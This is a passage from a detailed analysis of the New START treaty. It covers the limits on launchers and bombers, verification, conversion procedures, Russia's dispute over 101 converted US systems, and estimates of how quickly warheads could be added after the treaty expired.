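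A country could have built launchers for a prototype missile, but it would have had to fit them under the limit of 800 before putting any into service. It also had to keep prototype missiles away from submarine bases and the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases, which made it harder to add them covertly to an operating force. Neither side had a prototype when the treaty was signed. Russia's newest land-based missile, the RS-24, had been a prototype under START, but Russia listed it as an existing type in New START, so its launchers counted toward the limit from the beginning.

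The permitted sites for an empty mobile launcher were ICBM bases, factories, loading and repair facilities, storage, conversion or elimination facilities, training facilities, test ranges and space launch facilities. The list covered almost every legitimate reason for having an empty launcher. The restriction came from the duty to declare each site to the other side. As with stored missiles, one sighting at an undeclared site was enough to prove a violation. The 30-day limit on transit kept a country from claiming that a missing launcher was always on the road.

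A country could not quietly start using a site again after closing it and taking it off the list. Launchers, missiles and bombers could pass through, and bombers could visit, but none could stay.

New START had no location rule for empty submarine tubes, and one would probably have achieved little. Nobody can remove a tube from a submarine and hide it, and the submarine has to be free to go to a shipyard for repairs.

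### How each side checked

The two governments recorded all this in their shared database. They exchanged complete data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and every six months after that. Between exchanges, each had five days to report any event that changed an entry, except a change in warhead numbers. A typical notice gave the type of equipment, the place, the date and the new numbers. Notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the two capitals that handle such messages. For each silo at a base, the database gave coordinates to the nearest minute of arc, or within about two kilometres. The parties kept these details confidential, but either could publish the totals.

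Most of these notices came after the event. A country with room under the deployed limit could have filled several empty silos in a week and reported each one up to five days later without breaking any rule. In situations like this, Article VIII required a country that thought its own actions could look ambiguous to reassure the other side, for instance by telling it in advance about an increase in readiness. This duty was weak because it depended on the country's own judgment, and a country preparing for breakout would be unlikely to call its actions ambiguous. The other side could still raise the matter in the Commission.

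Missiles and nuclear-equipped bombers had unique identifiers that inspectors could compare with the database. If the database listed a missile in a silo at one base and inspectors found it in a storage building elsewhere, the owner had to explain the difference. This made it risky to declare a silo empty while keeping a missile in it, because the owner would have to falsely list that missile somewhere else.

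The parties did not require identifiers on launchers. Silos do not move, and tubes move only with their submarines, so their position was enough to identify them. An empty mobile launcher can move and had no identifier of its own, which may be one reason the rules about its location were so strict.

The two sides did much of the remaining verification by satellite. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its weapons from them. But the promise not to hide weapons did not apply to the usual shelters and covers at ICBM bases, and a satellite could rarely show whether a silo held a missile, which determined whether the silo counted as deployed.

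The parties needed inspectors to check whether a launcher was deployed. A team of up to ten people could arrive with as little as 32 hours' notice. The treaty provided for ten inspections a year at operating bases, called Type One, and eight at other places, called Type Two.

Type One inspections are best known for counting warheads, but the inspectors also checked how many launchers and bombers at the base were deployed and non-deployed, and looked for undeclared ones. The hosts had to brief the inspectors beforehand on what was at the base, and the inspectors could check both the briefing and the database. The briefing could cover changes too recent to have been reported. If a crew had emptied a silo two days earlier and had not yet sent notice, the hosts could say so and the inspectors could confirm it.

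Inspectors could use Type Two inspections to check stored equipment, confirm a conversion or elimination, and make sure that closed sites were not in use again. Each side could therefore use almost half of its 18 annual inspections to check equipment that was idle or no longer counted.

Shipyards were exempt from inspection, even though they could hold dozens of empty launchers. The database listed a submarine in overhaul at its home base, so the shipyard did not have to be listed as a site open to inspection. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives two reasons for the exemption. Neither navy could adequately protect its sensitive equipment and technology from inspectors in a shipyard, and satellites can generally keep track of submarines. START had a similar arrangement.

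The exemption was a smaller gap than it may appear. The US Navy loads its missiles at submarine bases, so a Trident submarine had to return from the shipyard to a base before it could load them. Satellites could detect its arrival, and inspectors could visit the base. Russia also used separate loading facilities on shore, which were among the sites it would have had to declare.

Inspectors could not visit the flight test centres for bombers either, so the parties capped test bombers at ten per side. Without the cap, a country could have relabelled 40 bombers as test aircraft and moved them to a test centre. This would have removed them from the deployed count and from inspection, though they would still have counted toward the total limit.

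## How launchers left the count and how both sides reached 800

Emptying a silo or flying a bomber to a depot lowered a country's deployed count but left its total unchanged. To lower the total, the country had to eliminate or convert the silo or bomber under Part Three of the Protocol. Elimination made a launcher or bomber permanently inoperable. Conversion removed only a launcher's ability to launch long-range missiles or a bomber's ability to deliver nuclear weapons, so a submarine with converted launchers or a converted bomber could stay in service.

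The Protocol also used the word "conversion" for refitting a launcher to take a different type of missile. A launcher converted in that sense stayed in the count.

### Elimination and conversion

The owner could do the work at any declared facility or wherever the equipment stood. It notified the other side when it began, naming the procedure, and again when it finished. The second notice started a fixed period in which the other side could check the work.

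| | Elimination | Conversion out of the count | Checks after the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo | Dig it out to 8 metres, blow it up to 6 metres, fill it with rubble and earth or gravel, or use the owner's own method | No specific procedure | In view of satellites for 60 days, open to inspectors for 30 |
| Mobile launcher | Cut the erecting mechanism, its mountings and the levelling supports off the vehicle and remove the launch equipment | No specific procedure | In view for up to 60 days, open to inspectors for 30 |
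| Submarine tube | Remove the hatch, the fairing around it and any gas generator, which ejects the missile | One of two listed methods or the owner's own | If eliminated, submarine in view for 60 days; if converted, open to inspectors at its base for 30 |
| Bomber | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two | Alter the weapons bays and external attachments, or all the launcher assemblies, or use the owner's own method | If eliminated, pieces in view for 60 days; if converted, grounded and open to inspectors for 30 |

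The Congressional Research Service calls New START's procedures for removing launchers from the count far less demanding than START's. Under START, a navy had to cut the whole missile section out of a submarine to remove its tubes from the count. The owner of a mobile launcher had to shorten the vehicle by 0.78 metres, leaving it too short to carry a missile. New START let the owner keep the vehicle whole and use it for other work. If the vehicle stayed at a declared facility, the owner had to repaint it so that it looked different from a working launcher in satellite images.

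Satellites are less useful for checking a conversion, because most of the changes are inside the tube or the aircraft. So the first time a country converted equipment of a given type, it had to hold an exhibition to show the other side how a converted item differed from an unconverted one. For submarine tubes, it showed one of each. The comparison mattered because an agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed converted and working tubes on the same submarine.

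A launcher or bomber could also leave the count if an accident damaged it beyond repair, or if its owner made it inoperable and then put it on display.

### The owner's choice of procedure

Part Three let a country devise its own procedure for eliminating silos and for converting tubes and bombers. For eliminating mobile launchers or tubes, the country had to follow the procedures in the text.

A country with a new procedure had to describe it in a notice. If the other side had questions, the two governments discussed them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the first country had to demonstrate the procedure, though diagrams and photographs could be enough. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says that the country could use the procedure before the discussion ended. The Congressional Research Service adds that the other side had no right to reject the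 procedure.

But another paragraph of Part Three required the owner to choose a procedure whose results the other side could confirm. The two rules conflict if a country uses its own method and the other side says it cannot tell whether the method worked. The Commission could not settle such a case by a vote because it had only two members.

### The American total of 800

The United States had to remove 324 launchers and bombers from its first declared total of 1,124 to reach the limit of 800. It began with what SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls "phantom" weapons, which still counted toward the total although they no longer had a nuclear mission.

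In March 2013, disused silos were the largest group of American launchers still to be removed. The State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2013) lists 557 silos, 449 of which held missiles. The Air Force planned to fill the disused ones with gravel. By September 2014, the State Department (2014) counted 467 silos, 90 fewer than in March 2013. Over the same period, 24 B-52Gs, an old bomber model that had still counted as deployed, dropped out of the data.

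The Pentagon decided what to do with the working force in April 2014. Its *Report on Plan to Implement the Nuclear Force Reductions, Limitations, and Verification* (2014) gives the force the Pentagon planned to have by February 2018. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

| | Total in 2014 | Planned deployed | Planned total | Planned reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
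| Minuteman III silos | 454 | 400 | 454 | 54 |
| Trident submarine tubes | 336 | 240 | 280 | 40 |
| B-2 and B-52H bombers | 96 | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Sum | 886 | 700 | 800 | 100 |

The State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2014) gives an American total of 952 for March of that year, 66 more than the plan's starting figure of 886. According to the Pentagon's footnotes, the plan left out 53 disused silos that the Air Force was already eliminating and 13 B-52Hs that were out of service, which accounts for the whole difference.

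The Pentagon reduced the 886 launchers to 800 by taking four tubes out of use on each of 14 submarines, which removed 56, and by converting 30 B-52Hs to carry only conventional weapons. It did not plan to eliminate any of its 450 operational silos.

An earlier plan, which the Obama administration sent to the Senate in May 2010, included 720 deployed missiles and bombers, 20 more than the treaty allowed. The Pentagon eliminated the excess in 2014 by lowering the number of deployed land-based missiles from 420 to 400.

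Of the 54 silos in reserve, four were test silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The other 50 were ordinary silos at the three missile bases, and the Air Force would remove their missiles. The 40 tubes were on the two submarines that the Navy expected to have in overhaul at any time, each of which now had 20. Three of the six spare bombers were test aircraft, according to officials who briefed Reuters (*U.S. Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia*, The Moscow Times, 2014).

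Tests, overhauls and spare bombers thus needed 50 of the 100 places between 700 and 800 in this plan. The United States used the other 50 for silos that it could have done without.

### Why the United States kept 50 empty silos

Officials justified the plan by its flexibility. One told Reuters that it provided "a bit of a hedge", and the Department of Defense wanted to be able to compensate if one kind of weapon developed a technical fault.

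Domestic politics probably mattered more. Collina reported in *Pentagon Sets Numbers for New START* that the decision followed a strong push by members of Congress from Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, the states with the missile bases. Senators from these states had held up the confirmation of nominees for nuclear policy posts, and one of them said the group would now let the nominations go ahead. Congress had also restricted funding for an environmental study that the Air Force needed before it could eliminate any of these silos.

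The states had jobs to protect, and the general in command of the missiles said that keeping the silos would avoid any personnel cuts, because the Air Force would still need all 45 launch control centres and the same number of maintenance staff. The Air Force also removed the 50 missiles evenly from the three bases so that no squadron had to close.

In December 2014 Congress made the choice a legal duty. A law recorded in a note to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear force reductions* required the Secretary of Defense to keep every silo that held a missile on that date in at least "warm" status while New START was in effect. A warm silo stayed connected to its missile field's command system, and the Air Force could make it fully operational again by putting a missile in. The 50 missiles went into storage. The Federation of American Scientists saw no strategic need to keep the silos warm or the missiles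 in storage.

Collina wrote that keeping the silos meant the military would have to make other cuts to get down to 800. Reaching that total did require other cuts, but most of them would have happened anyway. The Navy had planned since 2010 to cut each submarine to 20 tubes. With 400 land-based missiles and 240 submarine missiles deployed, the limit of 700 left room for only 60 deployed bombers, whether or not the empty silos were kept.

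Under the total limit, each empty silo took a place that another launcher could have used, as the State Department had told the Senate it would. But the constraint was weak, because the United States could keep 50 empty silos without giving up anything it planned to deploy.

### Taking tubes and bombers out of use

The 56 tubes were more than two whole submarines' worth under the old arrangement of 24 each, but the Navy kept all 14 submarines.

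The Congressional Research Service expected the Navy to remove each tube's hatch, fairing and gas generator. Officials told Reuters only that the alterations would make the tubes unusable. The Navy did the work during maintenance periods it had already scheduled. The first submarine was due in October 2014, so the Pentagon had to announce its plan that April.

Most of the tubes then left the count quickly. The United States declared 320 tubes in September 2016, so it had finished work on only four submarines. A year later its launcher total had fallen by 48 to 800, which matches the remaining 40 tubes and eight more B-52Hs. The Navy had therefore completed the last ten submarines within about twelve months, although it may have started some of them earlier.

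The bombers were cheap to convert. The Department of Defense budgeted $1 million for bomber conversion from 2014 to 2018, or about $33,000 for each of 30 aircraft. It budgeted $30.9 million to eliminate the 53 remaining disused silos, or more than $500,000 each. The bomber figure may leave out the wages of technicians the Air Force already employed, but it does not suggest major changes to the aircraft.

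By March 2019 the Air Force had 41 B-52Hs equipped only for conventional weapons, according to the State Department (2019). The 2014 plan accounts for 30 of them, and the other 11 presumably came from the 13 already out of service.

In the same data, 56 silos, 71 tubes and 17 bombers were non-deployed on 1 March 2019, a total of 144 instead of the planned 100. The plan had included only 40 non-deployed tubes. The Congressional Research Service attributes such shortfalls in the deployed force to maintenance, which often took more equipment out of service than the Pentagon had allowed for.

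From September 2017 to September 2021, the United States declared a total of exactly 800 in every exchange, while its deployed count moved between 651 and 675. It was always at least 25 below the deployed limit but had no room under the total limit. To add another launcher or bomber, even one for testing, it would first have had to remove an existing one from the count.

### The Russian path

Russia's total rose before it fell. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and the State Department's data, and "idle" in it means non-deployed launchers and bombers.

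| Date of data | United States, total | Of which idle | Russia, total | Of which idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,124 | 242 | 865 | 344 |
| March 2013 | 1,028 | 236 | 900 | 408 |
| September 2014 | 912 | 118 | 911 | 383 |
| September 2016 | 848 | 167 | 847 | 339 |
| February 2018 | 800 | 148 | 779 | 252 |
| March 2020 | 800 | 145 | 754 | 269 |
| September 2021 | 800 | 135 | 742 | 215 |

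Russia was replacing old missiles with new types throughout this time, and at first it added launchers for the new missiles faster than it eliminated old launchers. Its total of launchers and bombers rose from 865 at the start to 911 in September 2014, so it then had to cut 111 to reach the limit of 800, instead of 65. By February 2018 its total was 779.

This was legal before the 2018 deadline, but it meant Russia left most of its eliminations to the second half of the seven years. The Pentagon had also planned to make many of its reductions late, so the early data did not reliably indicate where either country would end up.

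Kristensen noted in *New START Data* that the United States first reached 800 in the September 2017 data exchange, when Russia was already below the limit. Russia's total continued to fall after the deadline, though not at every exchange. In September 2021, Russia still had 80 more non-deployed launchers and bombers than the United States because it deployed so many fewer.

The exchanges stopped after Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. As a countermeasure, the United States withheld its data from 1 March 2023 and its notices from 1 June, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). It could no longer check Russia's total against a declaration. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes a US assessment that still judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity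 above the treaty's limits in 2024.

### Russia's objection: 101 too many

On 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the United States had reached 800 partly by leaving out 56 Trident tubes, 41 B-52H bombers and four training silos, according to the state news agency TASS. With those 101 included, the American total by Russia's count was 901.

The ministry repeated the complaint in October 2018, saying that Russia could not verify the American reductions (TASS, 2018). It gave the figure of 101 again in a May 2021 statement (TASS, 2021; Euronews, 2021).

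Russia's complaint about the four silos is separate and weaker. The ministry said that the United States had renamed four "silo training launchers" as "training silos", a category that does not exist in the treaty. These appear to be the four training silos at American missile bases that the State Department told the Senate in 2010 fell outside the new definition of a launcher. Russia did not have to accept this reading, but the United States had published it before either country ratified the treaty.

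The other 97 were working missile tubes and nuclear bombers until the United States converted them. For these, the ministry relied on the paragraph about confirming results. It said the Americans had converted them in a way that kept Russia from confirming that the tubes could no longer launch missiles or that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. This is a narrower claim than saying the conversions had failed.

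The United States replied that it fully complied with the treaty and that its procedures made the tubes and bombers incapable of using nuclear weapons, as China Daily reported alongside the ministry's statement. The Protocol partly supported the US position, since it did not require Russia's consent to a procedure. Both governments could cite Part Three, Russia for its right to confirm the result and the United States for its right to choose the method.

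If Russia was right about all 97, the deployed count would have risen by less than the total. The 56 empty tubes would have added nothing to it, and the bombers at most 41. The bombers would have raised it from 656 to at most 697 in March 2019, still within the limit, and could have raised it from 675 to 716 in September 2020. The ministry's figure of 101 referred only to the total limit.

The dispute had little practical effect for several years. In February 2018 the ministry said it expected to keep looking for a solution acceptable to both sides. Russian officials later indicated that the United States should deal with the problem before the two countries extended the treaty. Russia still agreed to the extension in February 2021 without a settlement, then complained again three months later.

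Russia's objection to the conversions may have contributed to its suspension of the treaty in 2023. When the treaty expired, the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) cited poor implementation of "certain aspects of the Treaty" as part of the background. It did not name the conversions in that passage, and it used much stronger language about American actions that Russia considered contrary to the treaty's preamble. Russia could probably tolerate the conversions while it wanted the treaty.

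### How hard a conversion should be to undo

The two governments disagreed about whether the conversions could be confirmed, which mattered mainly because the conversions might be reversed. A bomber with a wing removed is plainly unusable, but Russia was worried because the converted tubes were still in the submarines and the converted bombers were still flying.

Part Three required a converted launcher to be "incapable" of launching a missile, but did not specify for how long, or how much work it should take to make the launcher capable again. Technicians can repair almost anything they have disabled, given enough time and money, so the word is hard to apply without such a measure. The State Department's analysis gave one for accidents, under which a weapon is disabled beyond repair if the cost of repairing it would be impractical. The same test would have suited conversions, but neither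 the Protocol's general rule nor the State Department's comment on that rule includes a test.

Russia accepted one set of physically reversible conversions because it could come back and check them. Before New START, the United States had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. START still counted them as holding 24 Trident missiles each, or 96 in all, because their missile compartments were intact. New START left them out of the count, and in return the United States agreed to exhibit each one within three years. If Russian inspectors found one of the four at a submarine base during a visit, they could inspect it again, up to six times in total over the life of the treaty and no more than twice for any one submarine.

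Silos for missile defence interceptors led to a stricter rule. The United States had converted five silos at Vandenberg for interceptors before it signed the treaty. Russia feared that the United States could convert more silos and then quickly change them back, and it wanted the five conversions reversed or the silos at least counted. The negotiators left those five out of the count and banned any further conversions in either direction. The ban barely constrained the United States, since its officials said that new interceptor silos would be quicker and cheaper to build than converted ones.

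A similar ban on converting submarine tubes or bombers would have forced the Navy to scrap whole submarines to eliminate a few tubes on each, and the Air Force to give up bombers it wanted for conventional missions. The easier rules saved both countries from destroying useful equipment. But they also left converted weapons that their owner might be able to restore, and after the treaty expired, nothing in it prevented the United States from doing so.

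The low cost of the bomber work and the speed of the tube work are some evidence for Russia's suspicion. They are not proof, because a part that takes an afternoon to remove can take months to replace if the owner has destroyed it and the factory has closed. The risk of breakout depends on how long it takes to restore the equipment compared with building a new launcher. Conversion is as good as elimination if restoring a tube takes as long as building a new one, but a tube that can be restored in a few weeks is not very different from an empty one that still counts toward the limit.

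The negotiators could have written a minimum restoration time into Part Three, but it would have been difficult to enforce. The owner knows best how fast its technicians can work and has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, while the other side has a reason to assume that restoration would be quick. An independent test would require restoring a converted tube or bomber and timing the work, which neither military would be keen to show the other.

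## How much rapid expansion the limit could prevent

A country breaking out of New START could add warheads in three ways. It could put stored missiles into empty silos, mobile launchers or submarine tubes. It could add stored warheads to missiles already in their launchers, which is called uploading. It could also restore launchers and bombers that it had converted and taken out of the treaty's count.

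The 800 limit restricted rapid expansion only by capping the number of launchers a country could refill. It did not limit how many warheads a loaded missile could take, and it did not count converted equipment. A converted launch tube would have counted again once restored, but a country breaking out of the treaty would already be ignoring the limit. Its rapid expansion would depend on the equipment it had when the breakout began.

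A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could have at most 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers, so filling the empty launchers could increase its deployed force by no more than a seventh. The cap limited growth in warheads much less tightly, because each country could choose its own mix of launchers. Filling a hundred empty silos with single-warhead missiles would add 100 warheads, but filling a hundred empty submarine tubes with eight-warhead missiles would add 800, more than half of the 1,550 that the treaty allowed.

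### Upper bounds for the American force

The figures below for refilling and restoring are upper bounds because they assume that the United States has enough spare missiles and warheads, and enough people to install them.

The Air Force keeps 50 empty silos ready for missiles. A Minuteman III now carries one warhead but can carry three, so filling all 50 silos would add between 50 and 150 warheads. The four test silos in California could add at most 12 more.

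The Navy planned for 40 of the 280 working tubes on its submarines to be empty, but more have been. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, the last data the United States released showed 220 missiles deployed, so 60 tubes were empty. Filling them would add 240 to 300 warheads if each missile carried four or five, the current average for a Trident, or 480 if each carried eight.

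Together, the silos and tubes could add at most 630 warheads, not counting the test silos. The Navy could not sustain the submarines' share, because another submarine usually goes into overhaul when one comes out. Unless the Navy postponed overhauls, the only lasting increase would be the silos' 50 to 150 warheads, about 3 to 10 per cent of the treaty's warhead limit.

Uploading could add far more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (February 2026) estimates that about half of the 400 loaded Minuteman missiles could each carry three warheads, which would add 400. It mentions the 50 empty silos when calculating a maximum of 800 warheads for the land-based force. But 200 missiles with three warheads and 200 with one already make 800, so refilling the silos would raise the maximum to at least 850.

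The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the submarines could theoretically carry 800 to 900 more warheads. It considers an increase of 400 to 500 more realistic, because planners would not want every missile to carry a full load. A submarine cannot launch only some of a missile's warheads, so full loads would leave a president fewer options for a small strike.

The bombers could take up to 800 bombs and cruise missiles, although the treaty counted 60 deployed bombers as only 60 warheads.

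Uploading warheads onto missiles alone could therefore add 1,200 to 1,300 warheads, about twice the maximum from refilling empty launchers. Loading the bombers as well would bring the increase to roughly 2,000. The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* gives a maximum of 14 warheads per Trident missile, depending on the type, rather than eight. Using that figure would raise both estimates, but the upload estimate would rise more because the Navy has many more loaded tubes than empty ones.

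Restoring the 56 converted submarine tubes would add at most 448 warheads, at eight per missile. Restoring the 41 converted B-52Hs would probably add none, because the 60 deployed bombers could already carry more than the 800 weapons that the Federation of American Scientists thinks are available. The extra aircraft would only let the Air Force spread those weapons over more planes.

| Route | Equipment | Most warheads it could add | Time |
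|---|---|---|---|
| Refill | 50 empty silos | 150 | Several years |
| Refill | 60 empty submarine tubes | 480 | Until maintenance ends |
| Upload | 400 loaded silos | 400 | Longer than for submarines |
| Upload | 220 loaded submarine tubes | 800 to 900 | Many months |
| Upload | 60 deployed bombers | About 740 beyond the 60 counted | Days or weeks |
| Restore | 56 converted submarine tubes | 448 | Several months, possibly years |
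| Restore | 41 converted B-52Hs | Probably none | Disputed |

### How long each route takes

Bombers are the quickest to load. The Air Force took them off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage, but hundreds of those weapons are at the bomber bases. Crews could load them within days or weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and bring in more from central depots. Loaded bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks, which is a reason not to keep them loaded for long.

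Adding warheads to the submarines' missiles would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port in turn. The land-based missiles would take longer. The War Zone notes that some of them would also need a different payload bus, the part that carries several warheads and releases them one by one.

The Federation of American Scientists expects refilling the 50 silos to take several years, even though the Air Force has kept them connected to their command system. Putting one missile into a silo is ordinary maintenance, so the delay presumably comes from having to do it 50 times with crews who also maintain the 400 missiles already in silos and are preparing for a new type, the Sentinel.

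A submarine in overhaul cannot take missiles until the shipyard finishes, and the Navy's mid-life overhauls of its Trident submarines each took more than two years. Money and orders might not speed this up much. *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026) describes the backlog that the US government's audit office found over ten years. The figure is not specific to ballistic missile submarines, but it suggests that the shipyards have little spare capacity for an emergency.

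So the total limit restricted a slow way to build a larger force but not the faster ways. It did cap the number of nuclear-equipped bombers, but the supply of weapons constrains the American bomber force more tightly.

Still, without the limit, both countries might have had many more empty launchers to refill. The United States eliminated about 100 disused silos to reach 800. If it had instead restored them and put a three-warhead missile in each, they could have held about 300 warheads. The number of idle Russian launchers and bombers fell by almost half between 2013 and 2021. Both countries might have scrapped much of this equipment anyway, as it was old and cost money to maintain. But without a total limit, either could also have built new silos and left them empty until it wanted to use them.

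### Limiting launchers and tracking missiles

Launchers are slow to build and easy to see, while spare missiles, which New START tracked but did not limit, are difficult to count. In 1992 Robert Gates, then the director of central intelligence, told the Senate that the intelligence agencies would have trouble counting the Soviet-era stock of missiles for mobile launchers. In 2010 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations cited his testimony and said the problem remained.

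START had capped that stock at 250 and let the United States station monitors permanently at the missile factory in Votkinsk to see what left it. The monitoring ended with START in December 2009. Russia had opposed continuing it because the United States had no similar factory for Russians to watch, and neither the Bush nor the Obama administration insisted on it.

New START replaced the monitors with a requirement that Russia notify the United States at least 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, and give the missile's identifier, so that satellites could watch the departure. The committee thought this would give a good idea of whether Russia was stockpiling missiles ready to deploy, but it still expected uncertainty about the exact number.

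A cap on spare missiles would have turned this uncertainty into a compliance problem. If the treaty had allowed 250 and American analysts thought Russia had between 200 and 320, neither government could have settled whether Russia was in violation. The treaty avoided this problem by capping silos and submarine tubes instead.

The argument is weaker for mobile launchers. A truck-mounted launcher can be hidden in a garage and may be faster to build than a silo. The treaty strictly limited where empty mobile launchers could be located, but this only partly made up for these problems.

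### Could a launcher fire twice?

The strongest objection to leaving spare missiles uncapped was that crews could reload some launchers after firing, particularly mobile ones.

The negotiators addressed rapid reload in the Fifth Agreed Statement, one of ten attached to the treaty. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the statement provides that producing, testing or deploying systems designed for rapid reload is "unwarranted and should not be pursued". START's concept of rapid reload covered only land-based launchers, but this statement also covers submarine tubes.

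New START does not define "rapid". The State Department told the Senate that the word means something similar to what it meant in START, which set a threshold of 12 hours for silos and four hours for mobile launchers. On that reading, taking 13 hours to reload a silo would not violate the ban. The ban also covers systems designed for rapid reloading, not the act of reloading, so a country could legally reload a launcher with its ordinary maintenance equipment.

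The State Department said both sides considered rapid reload unlikely, which is why they could agree to rule it out in such vague terms.

Reloading silos in wartime would probably be impractical, because the enemy knows where every silo is and a missile can fly between the United States and Russia in about half an hour, so the crew would be exposed to attack. A reload vehicle that followed a mobile launcher would be harder to find. Even then, spare missiles could enlarge the first salvo only if the country also had empty launchers.

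### The critics of 2010

The New START Working Group's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (Heritage Foundation, 2010) appeared three weeks after the treaty was signed. It argued that New START made breakout easier than START had. START had limited the weight a missile could lift and the number of warheads it could carry, both in tests and in service, and New START dropped these limits.

The critics were right that New START left room for rapid expansion. Under START, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, neither side could legally put more warheads on a missile than the number agreed for its type. Under New START, a country could leave some warhead places on a missile empty, which lowered its count, and fill them in a breakout.

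But in 2010 the United States had more to gain from this than Russia, because Russia normally kept its missiles fully loaded. The committee said Russia would have to produce more missiles and launchers to catch up, but could build the same kind of reserve without breaking the treaty.

The Federation of American Scientists believes that Russia removed warheads from some of its missiles to stay within New START's limits. It estimates that Russia could now add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to those on its submarines. That is roughly half as many as the United States could add to its missiles, and Russia would not need any empty launchers to do it.

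The Heritage paper also warned that some weapons might escape the count. Its main example was missiles on trains, which the Soviet Union had deployed. START had defined rail-mobile launchers explicitly, but New START defined a mobile launcher as one mounted on a "self-propelled device". A railcar is not self-propelled, so the paper concluded that Russia could deploy any number of rail-mobile launchers.

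The Senate committee examined this claim at length and rejected it. Article II's limits apply to all ICBM launchers, and the Protocol's general definition of a launcher covers one on a railcar. A missile in such a launcher would count as deployed. The narrower definition of a mobile launcher affects only other rules, such as where launchers can be and how inspectors examine them.

The committee had the better argument on the limits. It conceded that the detailed rules for mobile launchers would not cover rail launchers, and the Obama administration said that the two governments would work out rules if Russia ever brought them back. The committee recommended that the Senate formally state the committee's reading of the limits when it approved the treaty. Russia had eliminated its last rail launcher in 2007 and did not deploy another while New START was in force.

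Two other warnings in the paper concerned ballistic missiles on aircraft and on surface ships. The bomber rule would have counted an aircraft loaded with several multi-warhead missiles as one warhead. Neither country deployed such a weapon under the treaty.

The paper's claim that only the United States would have to cut launchers conflicts with its own numbers. It lists 809 Russian delivery vehicles in the last START data, nine more than New START's total limit of 800. The comparison is rough because START used different counting rules, but Russia did turn out to be over the limit.

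### Would cheating have mattered?

Five Republican senators, Risch, DeMint, Barrasso, Wicker and Inhofe, attached minority views to the committee's report. In the main text, the committee wrote that some members doubted the value of the new inspections, identifiers and notices, and acknowledged that New START had dropped the monitors at Votkinsk and most of the exchange of missile test data.

Gates, by then the secretary of defense, sent the committee a letter on the military significance of Russian cheating or breakout. The letter's test was whether the United States could detect and respond to a militarily significant violation well before it threatened national security. The treaty could pass this test even if a few hidden warheads went unnoticed. The committee concluded that it did pass, provided that the government gave enough priority to inspections and satellites.

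James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, went further, telling the Senate that even large-scale cheating would have little effect on the American ability to strike back after an attack, because submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive. *A Contentious New START* (Manzo, 2010), a summary of the debate, records Senator John McCain's reply. McCain asked what the point of a treaty was if cheating made so little difference, and whether the effect would still be small if Russia deployed two or three times as many weapons as the United States.

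Keith Payne, a critic of the treaty, objected to the standard. He argued that every administration since the 1960s had wanted other things from its nuclear force besides devastating retaliation, such as flexibility and the ability to reassure allies. Cheating might damage these even if the submarines survived.

Manzo thought that the critics had mistaken the administration's confidence for carelessness, but that Payne had raised a fair question about what counted as serious. He gave the example of 50 to 100 extra warheads, which would not save Russia from retaliation. Filling the 50 American silos with one or two warheads each would add that many. McCain's example was much larger, and refilling alone could not have produced it within the total limit.

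Part of Miller's argument was also weaker than it sounded, because he relied on bombers on alert and American bombers had been off alert since 1992. They would have survived a surprise attack only if the Air Force had first put them back on alert, which requires warning. The submarines at sea did not need warning to survive.

Miller's other answer was that the United States could upload large numbers of warheads if Russia cheated. The committee thought Russian leaders would take this into account, since they had complained about American upload throughout the talks. So the treaty's defenders were counting on the reserve that Russia had wanted to restrict. The cap on empty launchers left that reserve, the main American hedge, intact, which helps explain why the United States could accept the cap.

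### What happened after the treaty expired

The United States began preparing for the end of the limits before they expired. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, an arms control official at the White House, said the country might need more deployed weapons in the coming years and should be ready if the president decided on an increase. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Biden administration's nuclear strategy, published later that year, did not order an increase.

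Congress prepared for converted bombers and submarine tubes to be restored to nuclear use. In December 2024 it authorised, but did not require, the Air Force to make the converted B-52Hs nuclear-capable again once the treaty ended. In July 2025 it provided $62 million for work on the converted submarine tubes, to begin after 1 March 2026. If that paid for all 56 tubes, each would cost about $1.1 million, a small fraction of the cost of a new submarine.

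The funding suggests that the tubes are worth restoring, but it does not show how long the work will take. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to take several months, if not years, and expects strong opposition within the government. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, was more inclined to think the conversions could be undone. He said in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) that it was not as if the Navy had "poured concrete" into the tubes. He added that the Navy had been reluctant to explain what it had done.

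It is also unclear how easily the bombers could be made nuclear-capable again. By Russia's account, American technicians had removed a switch and a connection box for nuclear weapons from each converted B-52H, fitted a plate to block the switch, taken out cable connectors and capped the wires. Technicians could probably reverse this work if they had the parts, though The War Zone reports public disagreement over the cost and difficulty. A restored B-52H might at least be recognisable, because nuclear-capable B-52Hs have antennas on both sides of the rear fuselage.

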